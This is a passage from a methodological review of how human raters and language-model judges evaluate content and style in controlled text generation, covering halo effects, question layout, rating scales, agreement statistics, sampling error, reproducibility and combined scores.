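With separate tasks, naturalness no longer correlated with overall quality, but the correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose. Gehrmann and colleagues cite the first result as evidence that separate tasks make ratings of different qualities less correlated. The results support a narrower conclusion, because workers rating naturalness separately were also no longer shown the facts. For informativeness and overall quality, workers saw the facts in both versions, so only the separation changed.

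The increase may not mean a stronger halo. Workers also agreed with each other much more about overall quality when it had its own task (0.68 against 0.10 with RankME, where 1 is perfect agreement), and less random ratings can correlate more strongly. But these results do not show that separating the tasks is enough to stop one quality from influencing the rating of another. Most of the effect may have come from hiding information the rater does not need, which is an argument for the three-screen design of Xenos and colleagues.

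Naturalness and informativeness, the nearest equivalents of style and content here, were only weakly correlated even when workers rated them together. The strong correlations were with the overall rating. According to Kim, asking for an overall rating alongside specific ones can worsen the halo effect, especially if raters give the overall rating first. Researchers who want all three ratings should therefore ask for the overall one last or ask different raters for it.

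*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a larger competition on the same kind of text that followed this approach. The organisers collected quality and naturalness ratings separately and hid the facts from workers who judged naturalness. Separate tasks cost more because someone has to read every text again for each question. Xenos and colleagues' three screens are cheaper because they need only one reading, but a rater's first impression can still affect the later ratings.

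An extra reading costs little with model judges, and there is more direct evidence that scoring each quality separately helps. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models mark essays twice, first with all the sub-scores in one call and then with a separate call for each. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used one call per criterion in its main tests for the same reason. Xenos and colleagues also used separate calls for *AxBench*, but for emotions and personality traits they asked the judge for all three marks at once and told it not to blend them. Given Sunkavalli's results, a general impression is more likely to have influenced those marks.

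### The order and layout of the questions

When one person answers several questions, the order can matter. Kim had 11 newly trained raters mark 30 essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. The halo effect among the raters as a group was about the same whether the criteria appeared in the usual order or in reverse, but smaller when the order was random. A possible reason is that a fixed order always draws the most attention to the same criterion. In eye-tracking research that Kim cites, raters looked longest at the first criterion on the form and least at the last.

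This was a small study, and random order does not fit every design. Xenos and colleagues could not show the concept first without spoiling the fluency question. Because the order was fixed, they also cannot tell whether the concept marks would have differed if raters had given them first.

Research on labelling tweets shows how much the layout alone can change the answers. Raters decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language, two qualities that overlap much as style and topic can. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, summarise an earlier experiment:

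| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Raters labelled more tweets as hate speech when they answered the hate-speech question before the one about offensive language, possibly because those who had not yet had a chance to call a tweet offensive used the hate-speech label instead. Putting both questions on one screen increased the share of tweets labelled offensive by about five percentage points.

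*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in ratings of 3,000 tweets. Asking the questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about six percentage points. The layout affected the ratings in both studies, but nobody could have used the first result to correct the second.

Testing the form on a model judge doesn't replace testing it on people either. When Reiter and colleagues gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, asking the questions together raised the share labelled offensive by 2.7 points. The models' answers also varied more across layouts than people's did. The spread was 1.4 times as large for offensive language and 1.9 times as large for hate speech, although the two groups were not given exactly the same set of layouts.

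### Wording that creates or removes a trade-off

Xenos and colleagues took their rating scale from *AxBench*, where the top mark for the concept requires a "more natural integration" into the text. They found that raters read "natural" as "suitable". Such a rater would lower the concept mark for a recipe that kept mentioning islands because islands do not belong in a recipe, even though the steering was meant to put them there.

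Under that reading, the recipe loses marks twice for the same fault, once for relevance on the second screen and again for the concept. Stronger steering would look worse than it is, because the more the concept intruded on the request, the less credit the method would get for expressing it. Xenos and colleagues therefore told raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the text. They do not report how much this changed the marks.

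Their tests on emotion involve a similar choice, but here the instruction applies to the relevance question. The model judge scored answers to neutral requests, such as a short story about grocery shopping, for emotion, fluency and relevance to the task. The instructions say that expressing the emotion "is NOT drift", so a story in which the shopper rages at the cashier can still get full marks for relevance as long as it remains about shopping.

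This instruction makes sense because the requests do not mention emotion, and a strict judge could otherwise treat any emotion as a departure from the task. Every successful method would then show a trade-off simply because of how the question was defined.

But the instruction also leaves out of the rating a side effect that a user might care about. With the islands, raters are told to ignore the intrusion on the concept screen, but the relevance score still reflects it. With the emotions, no score covers whether the rage suits the story. This also affects the main results for emotions, because Xenos and colleagues report the strongest expression a method achieves while fluency and keeping to the task both stay above 85 out of 100. If the judge counted unsuitable emotion as drift from the task, some methods would fall below 85 sooner and get a lower score.

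The same decision comes up for any style. Suppose a user asks for safety instructions in the style of a pirate and gets accurate instructions that are tiresome to follow. Raters asked whether the text is about the right subject will find no loss of content, while raters asked whether it does what the user wanted may well find one. Both questions are reasonable, but results from one should not be used as evidence about the other.

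Readers often cannot check which question raters answered. Gehrmann and colleagues report a review of 478 rating questions from published studies of text generation. The studies did not define the quality being rated for 279 of these questions and did not print the exact wording for 311. The review also found that "fluency" referred to 15 different criteria. The phrasing of a question can also influence the answer. "How much more fluent is A than B?" implies that A is more fluent, unlike the neutral "Which is more fluent?"

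### Scales, yes/no questions and pairwise choices

Numbered scales are the most common format. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of studies used them, and *Natural Language Generation* (2025) calls five-point scales common. A scale can record a partial loss of content, which makes it well suited to studying trade-offs. But raters may use only part of the scale. In Xenos and colleagues' study, comparisons between two methods on fluency or relevance tied 35% to 65% of the time, partly because so many texts received the top score.

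More points on a scale would help only if raters could use them consistently, so the anchors (the descriptions attached to the points) matter as much as the number of points. Raters can easily tell a forced mention of a concept from one worked in throughout a text, but it is much harder to tell a 6 from a 7 when neither is explained.

Yes/no questions are quicker and give results that are easy to interpret, such as the share of texts that stay on topic. They also let researchers directly measure joint success, the share of texts that meet both the content and style conditions. But they cannot detect a change that leaves the answer the same, which may be why GPT-4's ratings in the study by Ge and colleagues showed almost none of the content loss that the students recorded.

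In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two texts. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (de Langis, Koo and Kang, 2024) used this format to compare models trained to combine styles, such as negative and informal. For each of 100 prompts, three raters chose the text that fitted the target styles better and then the one that sounded more natural. Pairwise choices can reveal small differences that a scale misses, because a rater who would give both texts a 2 on a three-point scale can still say which is better.

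Comparisons do not show how good either text is. One text wins even if both ignore the request, so a method can win most of its comparisons while failing most of the time. Comparisons also do not prevent a halo effect, since a rater may pick a favourite and name it in answer to both questions. They can detect only what the questions ask about. De Langis and colleagues did not ask about content, so their human study could not have shown whether a model drifted off the subject. That was reasonable for their purpose, because their prompts were just the first four words of a text and left the subject fairly open.

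RankME combines the two formats. The reference text has a fixed number, say 100, and raters give 200 to a text that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. They do this for several texts side by side. There is no maximum mark for good texts to pile up against. With each question in a separate task, agreement between workers was higher than on the six-point scale for all three qualities:

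| Quality | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimates, one text at a time | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The format made a large difference for naturalness and overall quality but very little for informativeness, where workers could check the text against a list of facts. Style has no such list, so it probably benefits from comparison too. The main drawback of comparing every pair of systems is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three systems to 190 with twenty. Novikova and colleagues found that TrueSkill, which estimates each system's quality from a sample of wins and losses, ranked the systems in the same order as their full data, though with only three systems this was an easy test.

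None of these formats shows where a text went wrong. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, points out that ratings on a scale often come without an explanation and do not identify the faulty passage. Raters could instead mark and classify each error. For style control, this could distinguish a text that never addressed the request from one that began on the subject and left it after two sentences, even if both got the same mark for relevance. However, marking errors takes longer. Gehrmann and colleagues describe one detailed protocol for checking factual accuracy that took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text, whereas Xenos and colleagues' raters completed 17 or 18 texts in half an hour.

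## How far the ratings can be trusted

Two people can rate the same text differently even when the question is clear. Even when raters agree, other prompts or another run of the model would have produced slightly different averages. Both problems matter for style control because researchers are often looking for small losses of content. A drop of 0.10 in the average content rating may be due to the style or only to chance.

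### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same mark. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who were guessing would also match now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each chose ratings at random, using each rating as often as they usually do. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random ratings.

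Suppose two raters answer two yes/no questions about 100 texts, and neither rater says yes more often than the other:

| Question | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Kappa | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it on topic? | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Is it fluent? | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The raters agreed on 90 of the 100 texts for both topic and fluency. For topic, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. For fluency, each says yes 90% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 0.82 and lowers kappa to 0.44. The fluency kappa is low mainly because most of the texts were good, though it makes the raters seem careless. It still gives some information about disagreement, because the raters agreed on only five of the 15 texts that at least one of them called not fluent.

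Gwet's AC2 is less sensitive to marks bunched at one end of the scale, and it gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\text{AC2} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_a = \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\, p_{kl}, \qquad p_e = \frac{T_w}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k} \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

K is the number of possible marks, and p_kl is the share of texts that get mark k from one rater and mark l from the other. The weight w_kl is the credit for that pair, T_w is the sum of all the weights, and π_k is the average share of marks that are k. For a yes/no question, only identical answers get credit, so p_e for fluency is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC2 is 0.88. On a scale from 0 to 2, marks one point apart commonly get a credit of 0.75, and marks two points apart get none. Partial credit explains how the fluency ratings of Xenos and colleagues could reach an AC2 of 0.780 even though raters chose the same mark only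 71.1% of the time.

For numerical scales, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It compares the differences between texts with the differences between raters of the same text. In its simplest form, with m raters per text, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (m-1)\,MS_W}$$

MS_B is large when the texts' average marks differ widely, and MS_W is large when raters of the same text differ widely. If one rater gives three texts 1, 2 and 3 and a more generous rater gives them 2, 3 and 4, MS_B is 2 and MS_W is 0.5, so the ICC is 0.60. The Pearson correlation is 1.00, because both raters' marks rise by the same amount from one text to the next, and kappa is −0.29, because the raters never gave the same text the same mark. Some other versions of the ICC ignore a constant difference in generosity and would also give 1.00.

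The choice of measure also affects how much agreement real ratings appear to show. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of model-written texts, two writing experts scored each text, and their scores gave a kappa of 0.71 and a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Raters in a paper that reports a correlation of 0.87 therefore may not agree more than raters in one that reports a kappa of 0.71.

### Agreement on style and on content

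Ge and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of 0.83 for content, 0.71 for overall quality and 0.65 for style. Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, found a wider gap between content and style. Eight people rated 640 rewritten sentences from eight systems on a scale from 0 to 100, and each sentence was rated by two of them. Their ratings correlated at 0.86 for content, 0.66 for fluency and 0.52 for style, and style had the lowest correlation in all four groups of sentences.

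A likely reason is that raters can check content against the request or the source, but they have to judge style by their own idea of how Satya Nadella writes or how formal a formal sentence should be, and those ideas differ.

The statistics probably exaggerate the gap in agreement between content and style. In Ge and colleagues' main experiment, content scores averaged 0.55 across the four methods and style scores averaged 0.75, so the style marks were more bunched, which tends to lower kappa. If the raters used only 0 and 1, kappas of 0.83 and 0.65 would mean they gave the same mark to about 92% of texts for content and 87% for style. Correlations also depend on the spread of the marks, and rise when the texts differ a lot. Three of the eight systems that Lai and colleagues tested preserved content much worse than the others, and raters can easily agree about such obvious failures.

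In other studies, raters agreed less about content than about style. In *PSST* (2023), which covers rewriting text in the style of a public speech, three graduate students rated how strong the style was. Their agreement was 0.82 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Three evaluators ranked rewrites by how well the meaning was kept, and their agreement was 0.77. Those rewrites were 300 to 500 tokens long, so there was a lot of meaning to compare. In *So Different Yet So Alike! Constrained Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022), raters agreed more about similarity of meaning on short sentences than on long ones.

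Content is also hard to judge when the style changes the meaning. Raters in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* reached a kappa of only 0.173 on whether a review's content survived a rewrite that switched its sentiment. Masking the sentiment words raised it to 0.297, so some of the disagreement must have been about which words counted as content. Raters tend to agree more about content than style when the text is short and the request is clear, as in the study by Ge and colleagues, but this is not a general rule.

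Published agreement figures may also make style look easier to judge than it is, because researchers sometimes leave out the hardest cases. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019) included rewriting for political slant and for the gender of the writer. The researchers thought these styles too hard for crowd workers to judge, so they asked only about content and fluency, and the two tasks produced no agreement figures for style.

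### What averaging does

Averaging the marks of several raters cancels some of their disagreement. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the texts and not from the raters. If one rater's marks have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of m raters:

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.33, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 3.3 / 3.97, or about 0.83. A reliability of one third for a single rater means that for every unit of variance due to the texts, two units are due to the raters. Averaging ten raters leaves the variance due to the texts at 1 unit and reduces the variance due to the raters from 2 units to 0.2, so the texts account for 1 / 1.2, or about 0.83, of the total.

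The higher figure means that another panel of ten would produce similar averages. The marks of any two people on the panel still correlate at only about 0.33, so the figure doesn't show that readers agree. An average style score of 0.5 could come from ten people who all find an imitation half convincing, or from five who find it perfect and five who don't recognise it at all. A developer choosing one setting for everybody can use the average in either case, but it is a poor predictor of what any one user will think.

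The formula also assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If all ten think Trump's style consists of capital letters and exclamation marks, a text full of both will get a high average rating for style, and adding ten more raters who think the same won't correct it.

### Experts and ordinary readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues had readers choose between human and AI imitations of well-known authors. Their study also shows how much the ratings depend on who gives them. The 10,920 judgements came from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with college degrees. Readers saw the original author's passage alongside the two imitations when judging style, but only the imitations when judging quality.

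When the models worked from instructions and examples, trained readers preferred the human text on quality, while general readers preferred the AI text. The trained readers' odds of choosing the AI text were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one, while for general readers the ratio was 1.82. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's works, both groups preferred the AI text, with ratios of 1.87 for trained readers and 5.42 for general readers. If only one group had been recruited, the conclusion about the prompted models would have depended on which group it was.

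The groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

| Readers and AI texts | Style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted models | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| General readers, prompted models | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned models | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 0.26 | 0.12 |

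Trained readers who rated the prompted models' output agreed more about style than about quality. They could compare the output with the author's own passage, which supports the idea that raters struggle to agree on style mainly when they have to rely on memory.

Three trained readers judged each pair, compared with 19 general readers for the prompted models. For choices between two options, Fleiss' kappa is close to the reliability of a single rater, so applying the Spearman–Brown formula to it gives an estimate of each panel's reliability. For style, the estimate is about 0.81 for three trained readers and 0.68 for 19 general readers. The trained panel was therefore more reliable on individual pairs, but it was expensive, since trained readers received $100 for ten style comparisons.

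General readers can have a strong overall preference despite their low kappas, because kappa in this study measures whether readers favour the AI text on the same pairs. After fine-tuning, their estimated chance of choosing the AI text on style was 80%. If every reader had exactly that chance on every pair, kappa would be zero, because the choice would not depend on the pair. Large numbers of readers can still give a reliable estimate of the average preference, even if they don't agree on which pairs favour the AI text.

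Expert readers may also respond to things that have little to do with the question. With the prompted models, trained readers tended to reject texts that an AI detector scored as likely to be machine-written, and clichés explained about a sixth of that link. General readers showed this tendency much less. The trained readers had also written the human imitations, though nobody judged their own, so they may have shared a taste for a certain kind of prose. Trained readers are the better choice for judging how closely a text captures an author's style, and general readers for judging whether the public will enjoy it.

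### Chance differences between methods

Even perfectly consistent raters see only a sample of what a method can write. Suppose every text scores 0 or 1, and two methods with n texts each have average scores p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference, which shows how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

In the study by Ge and colleagues, the overall score was 0.30 for prompt tuning, 0.35 for the imaginary word without context-augmented learning and 0.54 with it. Each method produced 300 texts, from 100 prompts for each of three people. If the texts are independent and each is rated 0 or 1, the standard error of each score is about 0.03. Raters could also give half marks, which would make the errors somewhat smaller.

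| Scores compared | Difference | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.038 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| 0.30 and 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.039 | 0.16 to 0.32 |

The range for the small difference includes zero, so the ratings cannot show which method is better. The large difference is far larger than chance would produce. A study would need about 1,370 texts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true scores of 0.30 and 0.35. In the papers that Briakou and colleagues reviewed, raters usually saw around 100 texts per system. With 100 independent texts and scores near 0.5, only differences above about 0.14 can be distinguished from chance.

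The texts were not fully independent, because the same 100 prompts were used for all three people. If the model handles a prompt about cloning badly, all three texts written from it may suffer. If the three texts always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 100 independent results per method. The difference between 0.30 and 0.54 would still be clear, with a range of 0.11 to 0.37. The drop in content from 0.79 with plain instructions to 0.69 with the full method could then be due to chance. Its range is 0.03 to 0.17 with 300 independent texts, but −0.02 to 0.22 with 100, which includes zero.

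Sharing prompts between methods usually has the opposite effect, because a hard prompt lowers the scores of both methods and the difference between them varies less than the formula assumes. It is therefore best to take the difference between the methods on each prompt and calculate the error from those 100 differences. This requires the individual ratings, which researchers seldom publish.

Three people to imitate are too few to show how well a method would imitate a fourth, especially when one of the three is as distinctive as Trump, and adding more prompts would not fix this.

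### Repeating an evaluation

Another way to check a result is to repeat the evaluation. This is seldom possible with human ratings, because many papers do not report who the raters were. Automatic measures should be easier to repeat, because a classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, repeated the automatic evaluation of methods that control several attributes at once. Some results did not match the originals, and the rerun revealed errors in the earlier work.

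Lorandi and Belz (2025) later made a larger comparison in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They wanted to compare systems on equal terms, since papers had tested their methods on different prompts and with different classifiers. They found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or the use of given keywords, but only 10 came with both code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics did not match the others and added four well-known systems, for a total of 12 systems.

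Every system continued or responded to texts from four datasets, with three random seeds and the settings its developers had recommended. For sentiment and topic, three classifiers judged whether each output had the requested property, and the score is the average of the three. The researchers also measured fluency and variety of wording. For six systems they could set their scores beside published ones for the same dataset:

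| System | Property | Published score (%) | New score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight new scores were lower than the published ones, and three were higher. The correlation between the two sets was 0.31, which is not statistically significant, though eight pairs are too few to measure a correlation well. Anyone who picked a system by its published score could easily have picked the wrong one.

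The new scores may themselves be wrong. DExperts scored 50.5% on a task with two possible answers, and Multi CTG scored 50.1% on sentiment and 24.9% on a choice of four topics. A system with no control would score about the same. These results may mean that the methods do not work on these prompts, but a fault in the released code or in how it was run could also produce them.

Part of the variation comes from the classifiers. On sentiment, the system GeDi scored 95.0% and 97.6% with two of them but 81.0% with the third, which moved it from ahead of Prior CTG to well behind. Most of the original papers relied on a single classifier.

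Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems beat prompted general language models, but the language models they tested, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, are both from 2023. Their ranking is therefore more dated than their finding about reproducibility. The study also had no human raters, so it does not show whether human scores would have changed as much.

### Model judges in place of people

Model judges can rate thousands of texts cheaply, which removes most of the sampling error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make a strong case that model judges can also match careful human readers. They had 13 language models sort 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies into yes/no categories. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 165 crowd workers followed the same written instructions.

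Except for one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and more often than the crowd workers did. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among the students and between students and models. Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so a model that differs from a human label is not necessarily wrong.

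This is good evidence for questions such as whether a text is on topic, which resemble the study's tasks, but weaker evidence for judging whether a text sounds like a particular person. The instructions may also have suited the models because GPT-5.5 helped write them, though the main findings held in three studies that had detailed original instructions.

Direct tests on style are less encouraging. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a sample of someone's writing and asked which of two other texts was closer to it in style. The best judge, GPT-4.1, was right 96% of the time when the wrong text was by another author in another genre, and 81% when both texts were in the same genre. When a model had written both texts, one with the author's sample to imitate and one without, accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. That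 was not reliably better than BLEU's simple word matching, which scored 63%. Some of these errors may not be the judge's fault, since the imitation was not always closer to the author's style. Still, style control needs a judge that can tell a good imitation from ordinary model output.

*CARD* (2026), on personalised writing, compares a model judge's marks with people's on three tasks. The correlation was highest for titles of scholarly papers (0.725) and lowest for paraphrasing tweets in a user's style (0.655). *CARD* calls the judge a "trustworthy proxy" for people. That description is reasonable for averages over many texts but too generous for a single tweet, because the judge's marks account for only about 43% of the variation in people's marks on the tweet task.

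Automatic scores are usually better at ranking systems than at rating single texts, because random errors cancel out when scores are averaged. Lai and colleagues measured this with two small classifiers trained to recognise formality, an older alternative to model judges. The better classifier's scores correlated with human style ratings at 0.67 on single sentences and at 0.97 on the averages for the eight systems. The other classifier labelled only 58.6% of its test sentences correctly, little better than chance. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.33 on single sentences, but at 0.93 on system averages.

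A poor judge can therefore produce a high correlation across systems if some systems are much worse than others. The correlations fell when the researchers compared only the best few systems. Papers on new methods usually report small differences between good systems, and GPT-4 missed most of one such difference when Ge and colleagues used it to check their content ratings.

Averaging also cannot remove an error that affects one method more than another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found errors of this kind by damaging texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or changing a fact, and having models score the original and damaged versions on 11 qualities. Forty human annotators helped establish which qualities each kind of damage should affect.

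Spelling mistakes lowered the marks GPT-3.5 gave for grammar by 3.65 points, but also those for informativeness by 0.61 and faithfulness to the source by 0.69, although the information had not changed. Contradicting the source lowered the mark for fluency by 2.80 points, nearly as much as the mark for contradiction, which fell by 3.68. GPT-4 detected relevant damage better but also penalised irrelevant damage more. More detailed definitions and explicit instructions to consider only one quality helped little.

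This kind of confusion could create a false trade-off between style and content. A good imitation of a hasty text message contains misspellings, and if a judge gives it a lower content mark because of them, the ratings will show a loss of content that did not happen. The error grows with the strength of the style, so it would look just like a real trade-off. Human raters can make the same mistake, but an earlier comparison by Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's marks for different qualities were mostly more closely correlated with one another than human experts' marks were.

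The models in that study are old, but the newer judges in Sunkavalli's 2026 work on essays showed a similar tendency, though separate calls reduced it. Researchers can test their own judge for the problem with a method like Hu and colleagues', for example by adding misspellings to a few dozen texts and checking whether the content marks change.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models rate every text and having people review the texts on which the models disagree, since these are the most likely to be ambiguous or to expose a gap in the instructions. For style control, people would also need to check some texts on which the models agree, because if the models all mark down misspellings, they will not disagree about them.

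## What a combined score shows and hides

Separate ratings for content and style often leave open which method is best. In the study by Ge and colleagues, plain instructions won on content and a trained token won on style. To rank methods, researchers look for a single number, which they can get in three ways:

- A rater reads each text and gives it an overall score.
- A program combines the marks of each text into a composite score and then averages the composites.
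- A program averages the content marks and the style marks over all the texts and then combines the two averages.

Different ways of combining the scores can rank the same methods differently. Combining the averages also removes the link between ratings of the same text, so the result doesn't show how often a single text had both the right subject and the right style, which is what a user needs.

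### Separate averages and joint success

Suppose raters answer yes or no to each question. C is the share of texts on the right subject, S is the share in the right style, and J is joint success, the share that are both. C and S limit J but don't fix it:

$$\max(0,\; C+S-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(C,\, S)$$

The upper limit holds because every text counted in J also counts in C and in S. The lower limit comes from the case where no text fails on both content and style. The failures then add up to (1 − C) + (1 − S), which leaves C + S − 1. If 70% of texts are on topic and 60% are in the target style, joint success could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

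Its position between the limits depends on how the two successes go together:

$$J = C \times S + \mathrm{cov}(c, s)$$

The covariance, cov(c, s), is zero if being on topic is independent of being in style. It is negative if a model's texts tend to be on topic or in style but not both. The table applies this to the main results of Ge and colleagues.

| Method | C | S | Lowest J | C × S | Highest J | Raters' overall score |
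|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Imaginary word, without context-augmented learning | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Imaginary word, with context-augmented learning | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

All four overall scores lie within the limits and close to the products, partly for arithmetic reasons. With prompt tuning, 92% of texts have the style, so joint success can't be far from the content rate, and the limits are only 0.08 apart. The limits are wider for plain instructions and the full method, whose overall scores are 0.04 and 0.03 below the products, differences that could be due to chance.

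The scores therefore provide little evidence of a trade-off between content and style among texts produced by the same method. There could still be a trade-off between methods, since prompt tuning can lose the topic in most of its texts, whether or not a particular text is a good imitation.

The product of the average content and style scores is not a reliable substitute for the overall score, however. Ge and colleagues report ten more sets of the three scores, for smaller models, for rewriting and for the style of Hu Xijin. In eight of them, the overall score is within 0.03 of the product. In the other two, both for the full method, the product understates the overall score, at 0.51 against 0.60 in rewriting and 0.46 against 0.58 for Hu Xijin. Either the same texts tended to succeed in both content and style, or the raters were generous with the overall score.

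The limits are also approximate here, because the raters could give half marks. Suppose half the texts get 1 for content and 0.5 for style, and the other half get the reverse. Both averages are 0.75, so the formula gives a joint success rate of at least 0.50, yet no text has full marks on both. If a half mark counts as a success, every text succeeds on both, and the joint rate is 1, which is above the upper limit of 0.75.

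Krishna and colleagues measured joint success with yes/no judgements. A classifier decided whether each of 150 outputs had the target style, and people decided whether it was a paraphrase of the input. UNMT, one of two older systems they tested, had the right style in 77.3% of its formality outputs and kept the meaning in 22.7%. If style and meaning were independent, the product of these rates, 17.5%, would be the expected joint success, but only 14.7% of outputs did both. For both older systems on both tasks, joint success was 2.8 to 4.3 points below the product. Each gap is small enough to be chance, but we would expect this pattern if the outputs that kept their meaning were often the ones that had barely changed. Requiring correct grammar as well halved UNMT's joint success on formality to 7.3%.

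### What a conjunctive overall score measures

In Ge and colleagues' evaluation, a text needed both relevance and the right style to earn full overall marks, so the overall score is a rater's estimate of whether the text succeeded at both. Unlike the separate averages for relevance and style, it reflects whether the same texts met both conditions, but it isn't an independent measure of quality.

For example, these scores are not evidence that readers prefer texts with the right subject and style, because the raters had instructions to count nothing else as good. To test that claim, researchers would have to ask people who do not know the conditions how good each text is. They might prefer a plain, clear paragraph about C++ to a faithful imitation of Trump.

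### Combining marks before or after averaging

The harmonic mean of a content score c and a style score s is 2cs / (c + s), and researchers set it to 0 when either score is 0. Three hypothetical systems, scored from 0 to 2 on both content and style, show why the order of the calculation matters.

| System | Content and style marks | Average of each mark | Harmonic mean of the averages | Average of the texts' harmonic means | Texts with 2 on both |
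|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| B | Alternately (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| C | Alternately (2, 2) and (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The three systems have the same average scores, although B never writes a usable text. Computing the harmonic mean for each text gives B a lower score, but A and C still tie. A is always mediocre, while C is excellent half the time and useless the rest. Someone who can generate several texts and keep the best would choose C, and someone who publishes the output without reading it might choose A.

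With a harmonic or geometric mean, combining the average ratings always gives a score at least as high as averaging the combined scores of individual outputs. A paper that combines averages can therefore make a system look better, and the difference is largest for systems like B.

Krishna and colleagues built a program to exploit this. For the formality task, it copied its input unchanged 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random, unrelated formal sentence. The copies scored well on meaning, and the random sentences scored well on style. The researchers compared the program with UNMT and DLSM, two leading systems at the time, and with their own system, STRAP.

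| System | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Geometric mean of the averages | Product of the averages | Average of the sentences' products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 44.4 | 45.5 |

By the geometric mean of the averages, a program that never changes the style of anything narrowly beats both older systems. The last column is the score that Krishna and colleagues propose instead:

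$$J = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{ACC}(x)\cdot \mathrm{SIM}(x)\cdot \mathrm{FL}(x)$$

X is the set of test sentences. ACC and FL are scores of 1 or 0 for style and fluency, and SIM is a graded score for similarity of meaning. A sentence in the wrong style adds nothing to the combined score, however well it keeps the meaning.

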